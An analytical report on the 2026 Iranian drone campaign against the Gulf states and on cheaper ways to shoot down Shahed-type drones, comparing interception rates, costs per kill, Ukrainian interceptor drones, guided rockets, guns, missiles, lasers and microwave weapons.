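Iran and its allied militias launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones before the ceasefire of 7 April, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. Defenders intercepted about 90 percent of them. The UAE alone faced 2,210. Binnie (2026) reported in *Iran conflict 2026* that the UAE detected 812 drones in the first four days, or about 200 a day. The other 1,398 arrived over the next 35 days, about 40 a day.

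Iran chose its weapons according to the target. In CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026), Bondar calculates that drones made up about 71 percent of recorded strikes on the Gulf states between 1 and 8 March. The share was about 85 percent in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where Iran attacked many economic targets, but about half in Kuwait and a third in Qatar. Against Israel, which is much farther away, Iran relied mainly on ballistic missiles, according to analysts quoted in AFP's *Gulf defences unprepared for Iranian drones, analysts say* (2026).

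The UAE displayed the wreckage of the Shahed-136, the smaller Shahed-107 and the jet-powered Shahed-238. Another wreck apparently came from the Izhevsk factory in Russia and had a Russian antenna that resists jamming. If that identification is right, Russia may have begun supplying Iran with improved versions of Iran's own design.

The total is disputed. In written testimony to the Senate in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said American and partner forces had intercepted more than 6,000 one-way attack drones (Cooper, 2026, *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region*). That is more than the Washington Institute thinks Iran launched. Cooper's figure may include smaller militia drones, or count some drones twice because two countries claimed them, but he gave no breakdown. If it is right and the 90 percent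 interception rate also holds, Iran and its allies launched about 6,700.

The interception rate comes largely from the defending governments. The UAE said it had stopped 506 of the 541 drones it detected in the first two days, or 94 percent, according to Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* (2026). Park's CSIS analysis, *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, notes that the UAE published only detections after 9 March. Outsiders therefore cannot check the rate for the last four weeks. It is also unclear whether a country's count includes drones that American forces shot down over its territory, and drones that no sensor detected are missing from both the detection and interception counts. CSIS still finds rates of 80 to 90 percent plausible, because Ukraine reaches them when it has enough ammunition.

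### Which weapons stopped the drones

Early coverage focused on million-dollar interceptor missiles. Kelly Grieco, an airpower specialist at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that the UAE spent $20 to $28 shooting down drones for every dollar Iran spent on them. The Associated Press reported that the United States and its allies had fired hundreds, possibly thousands, of Patriots at missiles and drones before turning to helicopters and machine guns (WTOP's *Tracing the US military's learning curve on fighting Iran's drones* (2026)).

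Park, by contrast, writes that the Americans and the Gulf states generally kept Patriots for ballistic and cruise missiles. The Gulf states used helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and short-range ground-based weapons against drones, and the Americans had Coyotes, APKWS guided rockets and a newer interceptor called Roadrunner.

Direct evidence supports Park. On 8 March the UAE released video of eight Shaheds being destroyed. The Aviationist (2026) concluded from the slow rate of fire and the crew's voices that Apache attack helicopters had shot them down with 30-millimetre cannon. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that American and allied fighters and attack helicopters were shooting down drones, according to Defense One's *Fighter jets are downing Iranian drones* (2026). A British F-35 destroyed one that had got past the defences over Jordan.

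The American Patriot stock was also too small to have stopped most of the drones. CSIS figures reported in TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* show it falling from about 2,300 interceptors before the war to 1,030 at the ceasefire. If American crews had fired all 1,270 of the interceptors used at drones, two per drone, and never missed, they would have destroyed 635 drones, about a sixth of the roughly 4,000 that defenders stopped. Destroying all 4,000 that way would have taken 8,000 Patriots, more than three times the prewar American stock. Most of the Patriots must have gone to the more than 1,500 ballistic missiles that the coalition intercepted, since few other weapons can stop those. The Gulf states also fired Patriots, in numbers they have not published, but they very probably did not fire enough to change the conclusion.

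The US Army, which operates America's ground-based Patriots and THAADs, made about 1,200 interceptions, or 16 percent of the coalition's total. Gulf and Israeli forces, along with American ships and aircraft, made the rest. Central Command declined to tell TWZ how many the Navy and Air Force made.

So most drones were shot down with weapons other than Patriots, but those weapons were not necessarily cheap. At $35,000 a drone, Grieco's ratio implies that the UAE spent $700,000 to $980,000 to shoot down each one. That is far less than the price of a Patriot and close to the price of the missiles fighters carry, which Defense One puts at about $400,000 for a Sidewinder and $1 million for an AMRAAM. Helicopter cannon and guided rockets are much cheaper, but there are no public figures for how many drones they destroyed.

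Cooper said in March that his forces were spending much of their time shooting down $100,000 drones with $10,000 weapons. Both prices favour his argument, since most Shaheds cost much less than $100,000 and guided rockets cost more than $10,000. Central Command did not answer when Defense One asked whether it had used the rockets widely. In May Cooper told senators that the United States had "flipped the cost curve", according to the Washington Examiner's *US has 'flipped the cost curve' in countering Iranian drones*. He argued this partly on the grounds that cheap American attack drones had made Iran fire expensive weapons to defend itself.

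Fighters and helicopters have other drawbacks. John Waters, a former F-16 pilot, told Defense One that fighters struggle against large numbers of drones when friendly and hostile aircraft crowd the same airspace. Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters after mistaking them for Iranian aircraft. The Navy had lost one jet to the same kind of mistake in the Red Sea.

### What got through

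If a tenth of 4,400 drones got past the defences, about 440 did so in 39 days, or 11 a day across the region. Some did no harm. According to Binnie, the UAE missed 14 drones on the first day, and several fell into the sea.

The deadliest known strike on American forces came in early March, when a drone hit a makeshift facility at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. They were nearly half of the 13 service members killed in the operation, according to Cooper's testimony. As at Tower 22, the soldiers had little protection, and a stronger building might have saved some of them. Wouters (2026) instead places the deaths at Camp Arifjan, a large American base in Kuwait.

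Iran also damaged the sensors that defenders need to detect incoming attacks. Wouters reports that in the first days it destroyed a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar and at least two radar components of THAAD batteries, which he prices at $500 million each. He does not establish whether drones or missiles destroyed them. The price of the Qatari radar would buy about 31,000 Shaheds at $35,000 each. In *A dangerous imbalance is emerging*, Ari Cicurel of JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes US-Israeli security ties, argues that Iran had planned from the start to dismantle the network behind the interceptions. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* reports that the damage to bases was extensive but did not reduce the coalition's operations.

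Civilian targets suffered more lasting effects. On 11 and 12 March alone, Iran and its allies attacked energy sites, airports, ports and homes in eight countries, causing casualties and fires from Iraq to Oman, according to Long War Journal's *Iranian drones and missile barrages hit energy infrastructure, airports, and residential buildings* (2026). Nearly 70 percent of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting in the first three weeks were heading for specific oil facilities or the Eastern Province, where most Saudi oil lies. According to the Washington Institute, the combined drone and missile campaign cut Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17 percent, raised commodity prices worldwide and paralysed commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's only outlet to the ocean.

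Observers disagree about whether this counts as a successful defence. Rose argued during the fighting that it did. Iran wanted to frighten the Gulf states into pressing Washington to end the war, and he thought it had largely failed. Rose helped to set up the region's missile-defence cooperation as an American assistant secretary of state, so he has an interest in calling it a success, but intercepting nine drones in ten surely saved many lives. Cicurel replies that interception rates are an incomplete measure, because they count a drone that falls on sand the same as one that hits a gas terminal. The Gulf's losses came almost entirely from the second kind.

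### Why fewer drones did more economic damage

Russia launched more than 10,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine over nearly the same weeks. Ukraine stopped a similar share, so roughly 1,000 got through, compared with 440 of Iran's. Iran's campaign could match the damage of Russia's only if each drone that got through did about 2.3 times as much on average. The Washington Institute judges that Iran's campaign had much larger strategic effects, and had them in weeks instead of years.

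The institute's explanation is geography. Many of the Gulf's most important sites lie only 100 to 300 kilometres from Iranian launch points. A Shahed covers that distance in 33 to 100 minutes, much of it over water, where defenders cannot park gun trucks or put up microphones. Ukraine's crews can engage a drone repeatedly over hundreds of kilometres of their own territory. But since the interception rates were similar, the short distance cannot have helped Iran by letting a larger share of drones through. It probably helped because Iran could launch small numbers from improvised sites and still threaten dozens of valuable targets, and could keep doing so after its main launch sites were gone.

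The density of targets matters more. The Gulf states earn much of their income from a few refineries, gas plants and ports, most of them on the coast. Damage to one gas plant can cut a whole country's exports and raise prices for buyers on other continents. Russia mostly attacks Ukraine's power grid, which Ukrainian engineers have had four years of practice repairing. A hit on a substation there can leave a city dark in winter, which harms its residents more than a rise in the oil price would, but it has little effect on world markets.

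Attacks on ships have an outsized effect because owners keep their vessels away from a strait where a few have been hit. Shipping had already left the Red Sea for that reason, even though most Houthi attacks failed. In Hormuz, however, Iran also had missiles, mines and fast boats, and its navy declared the strait under its control on 3 March. Drones were one cause of the closure, but nobody can say how much of it would have happened without them.

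### Strikes on launchers and factories

The coalition also tried to destroy the drones before launch. According to Cooper, American forces alone made about 800 strikes on drone-launching units and storage, and more than 1,450 on factories that built missiles, drones and other weapons. They used their own Group 3 one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, which he said achieved the same effect at about a tenth of the usual cost.

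Iranian launches fell steeply. Caine said on 10 March that they had dropped 83 percent since the start of the war, and Central Command put the drop in drones and missiles together at more than 90 percent by 25 March (Heinrichs 2026, *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*). The totals imply a similar fall of about 86 percent in daily drone launches. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the first four days, or over 500 a day, which leaves about 2,400 for the remaining 35 days, or about 69 a day.

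The strikes were probably the main reason, but not the only one. Park suggests that the deaths of Iranian leaders disrupted command, and that Iran may also have been saving its weapons and launchers. The Washington Institute reports that Iranian crews deliberately changed their methods by spreading out, hiding drones in tunnels and civilian buildings, and sending smaller waves at more valuable targets such as radars, fuel stores and parked aircraft. On the day of the ceasefire, Iran and its allies still carried out about 137 launches, roughly twice the daily average since the first week of March.

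American estimates of the damage differ widely. Cooper told the Senate, in addition to his written testimony, that Iran had only a tenth of its drones left, according to The Times of Israel's *CENTCOM head* (2026).

| Date | Source of the estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Central Command | Drone factories and machinery damaged or destroyed | About two-thirds |
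| Late March | Central Command | Drone stocks, launch equipment and trained crews lost | About half |
| Late March | US intelligence, according to news reports | Drone capability confirmed destroyed | About one-third |
| 14 May | Cooper, written testimony | Missile, drone and naval industry damaged or destroyed | Over 85 percent |
| 14 May | Cooper, in the Senate hearing | Drones remaining | 10 percent |

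Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. "Damaged or destroyed" includes a workshop that can reopen in a month, while the intelligence figure counts only confirmed destruction. The last week of bombing was also the heaviest, which could explain part of the rise between March and May. Iran's stock also shrank because it fired drones, so "10 percent left" does not measure what the strikes achieved. The public visual evidence is thin. Central Command released videos that show 19 drones destroyed on launchers or in the open.

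Iran's drone industry is also easier to rebuild than a missile programme. The Washington Institute describes a network of front companies, university laboratories, start-ups and small workshops that supply engines, sensors and airframes, and expects Iran to recover much of its capacity before repairs are complete. Cooper told senators that the strikes had set production back by years. In the months after the ceasefire, Iran kept attacking but with far fewer drones at a time, which supports a position between these two assessments.

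### Asking Ukraine for help

Ukraine offered the United States a plan for defending against Shaheds more than six months before the war. Wouters reports that Washington turned it down because it preferred established American systems such as Coyote. In 2024 the Joint Chiefs' lessons-learned division had nobody working solely on Ukraine, according to Defense One. After the first Iranian salvos, American officials privately admitted to members of Congress that their defences could not intercept every Shahed.

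The United States then asked Ukraine for help, and President Zelensky agreed to send equipment and specialists. His conditions were that the help must not weaken Ukraine's own air defences and must strengthen Kyiv's position in diplomacy with Russia.

The Gulf states also turned to Ukraine within the first week, The National (2026) reported. Russia had fired 55,000 one-way attack drones at Ukraine in 2025, so no other country had comparable experience. The Gulf states were drawn partly by the Sting, a small Ukrainian interceptor drone that costs about $2,100. The US Army began sending 10,000 Merops interceptors, which cost about $15,000 each, only after the opening days of the war. Wouters thinks the troops had too little training to use them well.

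Bondar argues that Ukraine's results depend as much on trained operators, software that combines data from many sensors, and constant updates as on the interceptors themselves. The operators, software and updates are harder to acquire than interceptors, and a customer cannot import them in a week. By the time of the ceasefire, the Washington Institute saw the Gulf states moving towards cheaper layered defences, partly on Ukrainian advice.

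### After the ceasefire

The ceasefire stopped the drone attacks only briefly. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 18 June that opened 60 days of negotiations, but they were exchanging strikes again within ten days, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). On 8 July President Trump declared the ceasefire over.

The new attacks were much smaller. Kuwait reported intercepting 21 drones and four cruise missiles on 15 and 16 July, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 16, 2026*. Iran was also relying more on weapons that cheap defences cannot stop. A missile killed two American service members at a base in Jordan on 17 July, and the institute reported that Iran was firing fast, manoeuvring missiles to get past American defences. Better drone defences do little against these missiles, which use up the scarcest interceptors. By 27 July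 the American stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen to between 759 and 827, at least 200 fewer than at the ceasefire. American media attributed Trump's turn to economic pressure in August largely to these shortages.

Iran resumed small drone attacks in the autumn. On 10 October a drone hit a tanker off Oman, according to CFR's *Conflict With Iran*. In mid-November Iran sent six drones at an American air-defence radar in Bahrain (The Irish Times' *Bahrain intercepts Iranian aerial attacks as Tehran says it attacked US base*, 2026), and attacked a radar there again two days later. Bahrain said it had intercepted both attacks. On 18 November Iran sent drones at Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, its first attack on that country since September (Reuters' *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*, 2026). Iran's army said it was targeting American drone and missile installations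 at the base.

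## 2025 to 2026: cheaper ways to shoot drones down

No air force can afford to fire $762,000 Sidewinders at $35,000 Shaheds thousands of times a month, so during 2025 and 2026 Ukraine and Western militaries turned to cheaper weapons: interceptor drones, laser-guided rockets, guns whose shells burst near the target, small missiles, lasers and microwaves. Ukraine has built far more interceptor drones than anyone else, but Russia has already found a way to make them less effective.

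### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone is a small, fast drone that destroys another drone in flight. Most of Ukraine's are electric and have four propellers. A radar crew detects a Shahed and passes its position, height and course to a pilot on the ground, who launches the interceptor and flies it close enough to see the target through the onboard camera. The pilot then rams the Shahed or sets off a small explosive charge beside it. The newest model from Skyfall, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, carries 500 grams and can fly for 15 minutes and up to 30 kilometres, according to Rozouvan in *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV*. After a miss, the interceptor can try again if it is faster than the target and has enough battery left.

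Some interceptors burn fuel instead. The Congressional Budget Office notes that an engine adds cost but makes the interceptor faster and lets it circle over a base or switch to another target after launch.

Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, and more than 20 companies were building them. Output reached as many as 1,000 a day by early 2026, Just Security reports. By late April, the armed forces had received twice as many in four months as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026). Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said production was already two to three times what the forces needed.

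Most of these interceptors cost $3,000 to $5,000. A $35,000 Shahed costs about nine times as much as a $4,000 interceptor, so Fedorov overstated the difference when he said the interceptors cost dozens of times less than the Shaheds they bring down.

Interceptor drones accounted for 30 percent of all the Russian drones destroyed across Ukraine at the end of winter, according to Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the country's unmanned air defences (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Air Force Times reported a higher share around Kyiv, where interceptors made more than 70 percent of Shahed kills in February. That figure excludes other types of drone and comes from a heavily defended area.

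Many of the drones that interceptors destroy are not Shaheds. Fedorov credited interceptors with destroying more than 33,000 Russian drones of various types in March. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) gives a total of 408,000 drones for all weapons in just under ten months, only about 35,000 of them Shahed-type. The ministry says that crews record every hit on video and that Brave1, the state's defence innovation agency, checks it. This is stronger evidence than a unit's word, though the state is still checking its own forces.

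By April 2026, Skyfall's standard model, the P1-SUN, which costs about $3,000, had shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). By July the company claimed more than 5,500 shootdowns since the previous November.

### What a kill costs

The price of one interceptor understates the cost of a kill because some interceptors miss:

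cost per kill = price per interceptor ÷ success rate

The security council puts the success rate above 60 percent, and President Zelensky put the average at 68 percent, UNITED24 Media reported. At 68 percent, a $4,000 interceptor costs about $5,900 per kill, a sixth of the price of a $35,000 Shahed. If the success rate fell to 34 percent, a kill would cost about $11,800, a third of the Shahed's price. Even a $10,000 interceptor would cost about $29,400 per kill at that rate, still less than the Shahed.

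Halving the interceptors' success rate causes more trouble with timing than with cost. Two interceptors with a 68 percent chance each stop a drone about 90 percent of the time, assuming their results are independent. At 34 percent, it takes six to do as well. Six cost only $24,000, but the defenders have to get them all to the drone before it flies past.

The calculation also leaves out radars and crews. Kryzhanivska, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems, says Ukraine has too few pilots trained to fly interceptors at about 300 kilometres an hour. The magazine compares the skill needed for the final approach to a fighter pilot's. Brave1 and the American company Palantir are developing software to take over this stage, but it was not yet in wide use in spring 2026.

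### Why jet drones force a head-on approach

Russia introduced jet-powered Gerans, which fly at 350 to 500 kilometres an hour, to get past these defences. A P1-SUN reaches 310, so it can close a 3-kilometre gap on a propeller-driven Shahed flying at 180 in about 83 seconds, but it is too slow to catch the jets from behind. Skyfall's faster version, the JetKiller, reaches 370. It would need nine minutes to close the same gap on a Geran-4 flying at 350, and would have to fly about 55 kilometres, nearly twice its range. It could not catch a Geran-4 flying at 500.

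The crew therefore has to launch from ahead of the drone and meet it head-on, which gives the pilot only a second or two to aim. An interceptor that misses usually gets no second attempt, because it cannot turn round and catch up.

Each crew also covers less ground. An interceptor that is slower than a drone can reach it only from inside a wedge in front of the drone. The sine of the angle between the drone's path and the edge of the wedge is the interceptor's speed divided by the drone's speed, so at 310 against 500 kilometres an hour, the angle is about 38 degrees. If the interceptor takes off when the drone is 10 kilometres short of drawing level with the crew, it can reach the drone only if the crew is within about 8 kilometres of the drone's path. If the crew takes 30 seconds to launch, the drone flies 4 kilometres closer first, and the limit falls to less than 5 kilometres.

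Mobile gun crews also have little time to react. Faster drones can cut that time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*.

The number of jet drones rose very quickly. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, tracked launches and interceptions through the year. They found that Ukraine's interceptors did well in the spring, but that the gap between launches and interceptions began to widen in June, when jet drones arrived in large numbers. They blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the change. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026), in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, counts the jet drones that Ukraine destroyed in October, and Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in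 a week*, covers a week in late November.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Destroyed | Share destroyed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | about 350 | no figure | no figure | Harasym and colleagues |
| July | about 1,500 | no figure | no figure | Harasym and colleagues |
| September | 2,730 | about 1,500 (implied) | 55% | Fenbert |
| October | about 4,070 (implied) | 2,688 | 66% | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine; Armed Forces of Ukraine |
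| One week in late November | about 1,100 (implied) | about 850 (implied) | 77% | Vivdych |

The implied October figure is consistent with the other official numbers. If Ukraine destroyed 2,688 jet drones, or 66 percent of those launched, Russia launched about 4,070, which is 63 percent of the month's 6,473 Shahed-type drones. But the September figures conflict. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) lists 1,935 jet drones destroyed, which would be 71 percent of 2,730, not 55 percent. If the ministry's count is right, the rate fell in October before it rose, and Ukraine's recovery was less steady than the table suggests.

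Much of the threat now comes from jet-powered drones. In the late-November week, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 of them and failed to stop about 70 other drones. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that interruptions to Starlink, the satellite internet service, threatened the improvement in interception rates.

There is no public count of how many jet drones the interceptor drones shot down. If the F-16s had the 40 percent share that Drapatyi gave, as Fenbert reported, they shot down about 1,075 jet drones in October alone. But in late September, RUSI put the F-16s' total since 2024 at "well over 1,000" one-way attack drones. Either RUSI's figure was very conservative, or the F-16s' share is lower than Drapatyi said.

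### The argument against propeller interceptors

In *Cheap Missiles, Not Drones, Will Win the Next Air War*, Goncharuk (2026) argues that NATO countries are investing in interceptors that Russia has already outrun. He writes that propellers limit a drone's speed and altitude, and that no modification will remove that limit. Pilots can no longer chase the target from behind, so they hit less often. He wants the United States and Europe to invest in cheap missiles, lasers and microwaves, and to use propeller drones to carry missiles and supplies.

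His physics is sound, but he overstates the difference in speed. He puts the jet drones at about 460 miles (740 kilometres) an hour, while RUSI gives a range of 350 to 500 kilometres an hour for the Geran-4 and the Ukrainian ministry gives about 400. At 400, the drone is only slightly faster than a JetKiller. However, the Geran-5 is faster, and Russia can fit stronger engines.

Goncharuk's business makes autonomy software for drones and robots, and the missile he proposes would depend on that kind of software. He concedes that nobody yet makes such a missile at the price and scale he has in mind.

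Propeller drones still made up more than a third of Russia's Shahed-type launches in October, and interceptors stop them cheaply. If Ukraine gave up its interceptors, Russia could go back to the slower and cheaper Geran. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues more narrowly and convincingly that the jets threaten the cheap layer that makes Ukraine's missile defences affordable, although they do not defeat the missile defences themselves. Ukraine must use an F-16 or an expensive missile against each drone that an interceptor cannot reach.

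Manufacturers have responded with faster interceptors. Bryan-Low collected the companies' figures at the Farnborough air show in July 2026 for *As Russia deploys jet-powered Shaheds, companies turn to faster interceptor drones*. The Sting data come from Unmanned Airspace's *Wild Hornets working on Sting 2.0 C-UAS interceptor*.

| Interceptor | Top speed (km/h) | Price | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
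| P1-SUN | 310 | about $3,000 | over 5,500 Shaheds |
| P1-SUN JetKiller | 370 | no public figure | over a dozen jet drones |
| Bullet | no public figure | $2,000 or less | over 1,000 propeller Shaheds |
| Faster Bullet | over 400, aiming for 500 | aiming for about $2,000 | in development in July |
| Griffen (jet-powered) | 350 | under $10,000 | one propeller Shahed |
| Sting 2.0 | faster than the Sting | 30% more than the Sting | in combat testing |

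Bryan-Low could not verify the claims. No interceptor with a published speed was as fast as a Geran-4 at full speed, so even the new models would often have to attack from the front. A dozen jet kills was also few compared with the 1,500 jet drones Russia launched that month. By September another version of the Sting had made its first jet kills, according to Katola, and its manufacturer was preparing for mass production.

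Jet-powered interceptors may fly faster, but their engines have to be cheap enough to use only once. In June 2026 a Ukrainian industry official told Janes that at least two companies were testing such interceptors and that one of the interceptors had just shot down a propeller-driven Geran.

### The trials in Latvia

European companies have less experience. On 26 May 2026, several of them demonstrated interceptors to NATO officers at the alliance's new test range for uncrewed systems at Sēlija in central Latvia. Ruitenberg (2026) watched the flights and described them in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*. The interceptors flew over a cleared square of grass and sand, 2 kilometres on each side, in light rain that made it harder to see.

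The Latvian company Eraser failed to bring down the target drone on its first attempt but succeeded on a later one. The Kreuger 100, from the Swedish company Nordic Air Defence, hit its target on the first and third attempts and missed on the second. Blaze, a four-rotor interceptor from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, brought down its target. Radar detects the target, software recognises it on camera and follows it, and an operator decides whether to set off the warhead.

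Four of the six attempts that Ruitenberg describes succeeded. That is close to Zelensky's 68 percent, but with only six attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 95 percent. The conditions were also easier than in combat, because the crews knew a target was coming, and it was not a Geran flying at 400 kilometres an hour.

Major Modris Kairišs, who heads Latvia's centre for autonomous systems, said that drones were "a couple of steps ahead" of the defences against them. Ruitenberg quotes an analyst at the research firm PitchBook who advised investors to look for systems that cost less than $30,000 per engagement against Shaheds. At a 67 percent success rate, an interceptor would have to cost less than about $20,000 to keep the average cost per kill below $30,000. The Ukrainian models cost well under $20,000.

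Latvia sent mobile teams with interceptors from Origin Robotics and Eraser to its eastern border without waiting for better results. By November, the teams were chasing intruding drones there.

### Laser-guided rockets

APKWS, the guided rocket that American fighters used over the Red Sea, has sensors that detect laser light reflected off the drone and small fins that steer towards it. The crew must keep a laser pointed at the drone until the rocket arrives. Each rocket costs $25,000 to $35,000, about as much as a Shahed.

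The main advantage of APKWS rockets over missiles is that an aircraft can carry more of them. In April 2026 the British manufacturer BAE Systems announced that a Typhoon fighter had hit a ground target with an APKWS rocket in a company-funded trial. A Typhoon with two seven-round pods would carry 14 rockets as well as its usual missiles, Inside Unmanned Systems reports. The trial showed that the aircraft can fire the rocket accurately, but hitting a ground target is much easier than finding and hitting a small black drone at night. The rockets' combat record over the Red Sea is better evidence that they work against drones. Ukrainian F-16s also had the rockets by late 2025.

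Fog and thick cloud scatter the laser, so the crew needs a reasonably clear view, and many Gerans turn or dive when they detect the laser. Demand in the Middle East and Europe has also made the rockets scarce, though the French company Thales makes a possible alternative. The rockets' price also excludes the fighter's flying hours, which are expensive and limited.

### Guns with shells that burst near the target

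An ordinary bullet has to hit a drone that may be less than a metre across. A shell with a proximity fuze has a small sensor that sets it off near the target, spreading fragments over a wider area. The US Army plans to use 30-millimetre air-bursting shells on a later version of the Stout, its short-range air defence vehicle.

In September 2025, Pettyjohn called purpose-built ammunition "so sensible and so easy" in Breaking Defense's *US counter-drone defenses 'insufficient' as China scales up unmanned capabilities*. She said only the Navy had done much with it, by adapting shells for its five-inch guns. She suggested giving infantry battalions a couple of trucks with cannon, as Ukraine does.

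The cost depends on how many shells a crew fires. A burst of 30 costs less than a $35,000 Shahed if each shell costs less than about $1,170. For the same burst to cost less than a $500 FPV drone, each shell would have to cost less than about $17, so proximity-fuzed shells are worth the cost against FPV drones only if very few are needed or the drone's target is valuable.

Drone speed is again the main difficulty. If a gun can hit drones within a kilometre, a propeller-driven Shahed flying straight at it is in range for 20 seconds, long enough for the Stout's cannon to fire about 67 shells at 200 rounds a minute. A jet drone at 450 kilometres an hour is in range for 8 seconds, long enough for about 27 shells. The crew must also be near the drone's path, and shells that do not explode fall on whatever is below.

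Ukraine has made guns more mobile by putting them in light aircraft. One An-28, a small transport plane with a rapid-firing machine gun and an infrared sensor, shot down several Shaheds in a single flight. Yak-52 training aircraft and A-22 ultralights have also shot down drones. These aircraft are cheap to fly and can move to meet a raid, but they are too slow to chase jet-powered drones.

The Army has bought the SMASH 3000, a rifle sight for soldiers on foot. The sight delays the shot until its sensors calculate a probable hit. The soldier still has to see the drone, raise the rifle and track it in time.

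### Small missiles

A missile's rocket motor makes it faster than an interceptor drone. It can catch a jet drone from behind or from the side, so the crew does not have to be directly in front of the drone. Most shoulder-fired missiles are built for crewed aircraft and usually follow the target's heat. The Congressional Budget Office says better rocket motors and sensors have made newer ones smaller, cheaper and more effective against small aircraft.

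Goncharuk thinks mass production could bring the price of a guided missile down to thousands of dollars, or low tens of thousands. If a missile hits 80 percent of the time, a $10,000 missile would cost $12,500 per kill, while a $30,000 missile would cost $37,500, slightly more than a Shahed. He names companies such as Frankenburg Technologies in Europe and Perseus Defense in the United States, but most have only prototypes. Iran's 358 missile, which he presents as a model for the West, reportedly costs about $90,000, or as much as two to three Shaheds.

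Low-cost missiles for shooting down Shaheds were entering tests in Ukraine, according to Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Plans to Intercept 95% of Russian Air Threats*. At Farnborough, the European manufacturer MBDA announced an interceptor to counter large attacks by cheap drones.

Missiles are much harder to make than drones. A small workshop can assemble an interceptor drone from commercial parts, but rocket motors, guidance systems and fuzes need specialist factories and engineers. Goncharuk notes that American arms-export rules apply as soon as a start-up builds anything resembling a missile. A missile with an explosive warhead is also more dangerous to people below than a small interceptor, which limits its use over towns in peacetime.

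### High-energy lasers

A laser weapon heats one spot on the drone until its body, wing or motor fails. It needs no ammunition, and AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, claims that its LOCUST X3 costs less than $5 a shot. That is believable if it covers only electricity. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a 50-kilowatt laser draws about 150 kilowatts, so a 20-second shot uses less than one kilowatt-hour. But the $5 figure excludes the price of the laser. If a laser cost $10 million and shot down 200 drones in its lifetime, that would add $50,000 to each kill.

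The beam can engage only one drone at a time, and the budget office says it has to stay on the target for tens of seconds. If it reaches 3 kilometres and needs 20 seconds for each drone, it could destroy three propeller-driven Shaheds in a group before the others reached it, but only one jet drone flying at 450 kilometres an hour. Rain, fog and dust weaken the beam. A vehicle carrying the weapon also needs room for its power supply and cooling.

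The US Army sent Stryker vehicles with 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East, and media reports described the results as unsatisfactory. Army officials say the main obstacles are now reliability, maintenance and manufacture rather than beam strength. The budget office wrote in July 2026 that American lasers were still in development, although Israel said it had one in service.

### High-power microwaves

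A microwave weapon sends out a powerful burst of radio energy that induces currents in a drone's wiring and disrupts or burns out its electronics. Unlike a jammer, it works even if the drone isn't receiving a radio signal, so it can stop drones that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable or fly autonomously. It can also hit several drones at once, because its beam is much wider than a laser's.

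Pettyjohn considers microwave weapons the best answer to a large swarm, since guns and missiles take out one target at a time. She would use other weapons to "thin the herd" first and keep the microwaves as the last line of defence.

The best results come from tests. In August 2025 Leonidas, a weapon from the American company Epirus, defeated 49 drones in a single engagement. That December it disabled a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable at a government test site, which Inside Unmanned Systems describes as the first known case. Neither test involved an armed Shahed diving at a real target, and the result against 49 small drones does not show how the weapon would perform against larger ones, which may have better shielding.

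Range is the main limit of high-power microwave weapons, because the energy spreads out as it travels. *A Multi-Physics Simulation Framework for High-Power Microwave Counter-Unmanned Aerial System Design* (Jafari and Anbarjafari, 2026) simulated a modest 25-kilowatt design and found that its chance of stopping a small drone fell from 51 percent at 20 metres to 13 percent at 40. Short, much stronger pulses extended the useful range several times over. Larger weapons reach further, but they need more power and can damage friendly electronics nearby.

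One way around the problem is to fly the microwave emitter to the drones. On 11 February 2026 the American company Raytheon used a new version of its Coyote interceptor against several groups of drones in an Army exercise, then recovered it for reuse. Raytheon says only that the payload is "non-kinetic", and most reports assume that it emits microwaves. The company has not published the new version's price or how many flights it can make. If it cost as much as an ordinary Coyote, $126,500, and survived ten flights, each flight would cost about $12,650, and one flight could stop more than one drone.

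### A NATO squadron of armed trainers

For countries that face a few drones a week, the immediate need is an aircraft that costs less to fly than a fighter. Justin Bronk of RUSI has proposed a multinational NATO squadron of armed jet trainers used only to hunt drones.

Bronk starts with the wear on fighters, which has left Ukraine's F-16s with a repair backlog on top of a missile shortage. NATO's fighters have faced far fewer drones so far, but Russia builds enough jet-powered ones to keep sending them at little cost. Bronk wants to save the fighters and their best missiles for deterring a Russian attack, because no cheaper aircraft can replace them in that role.

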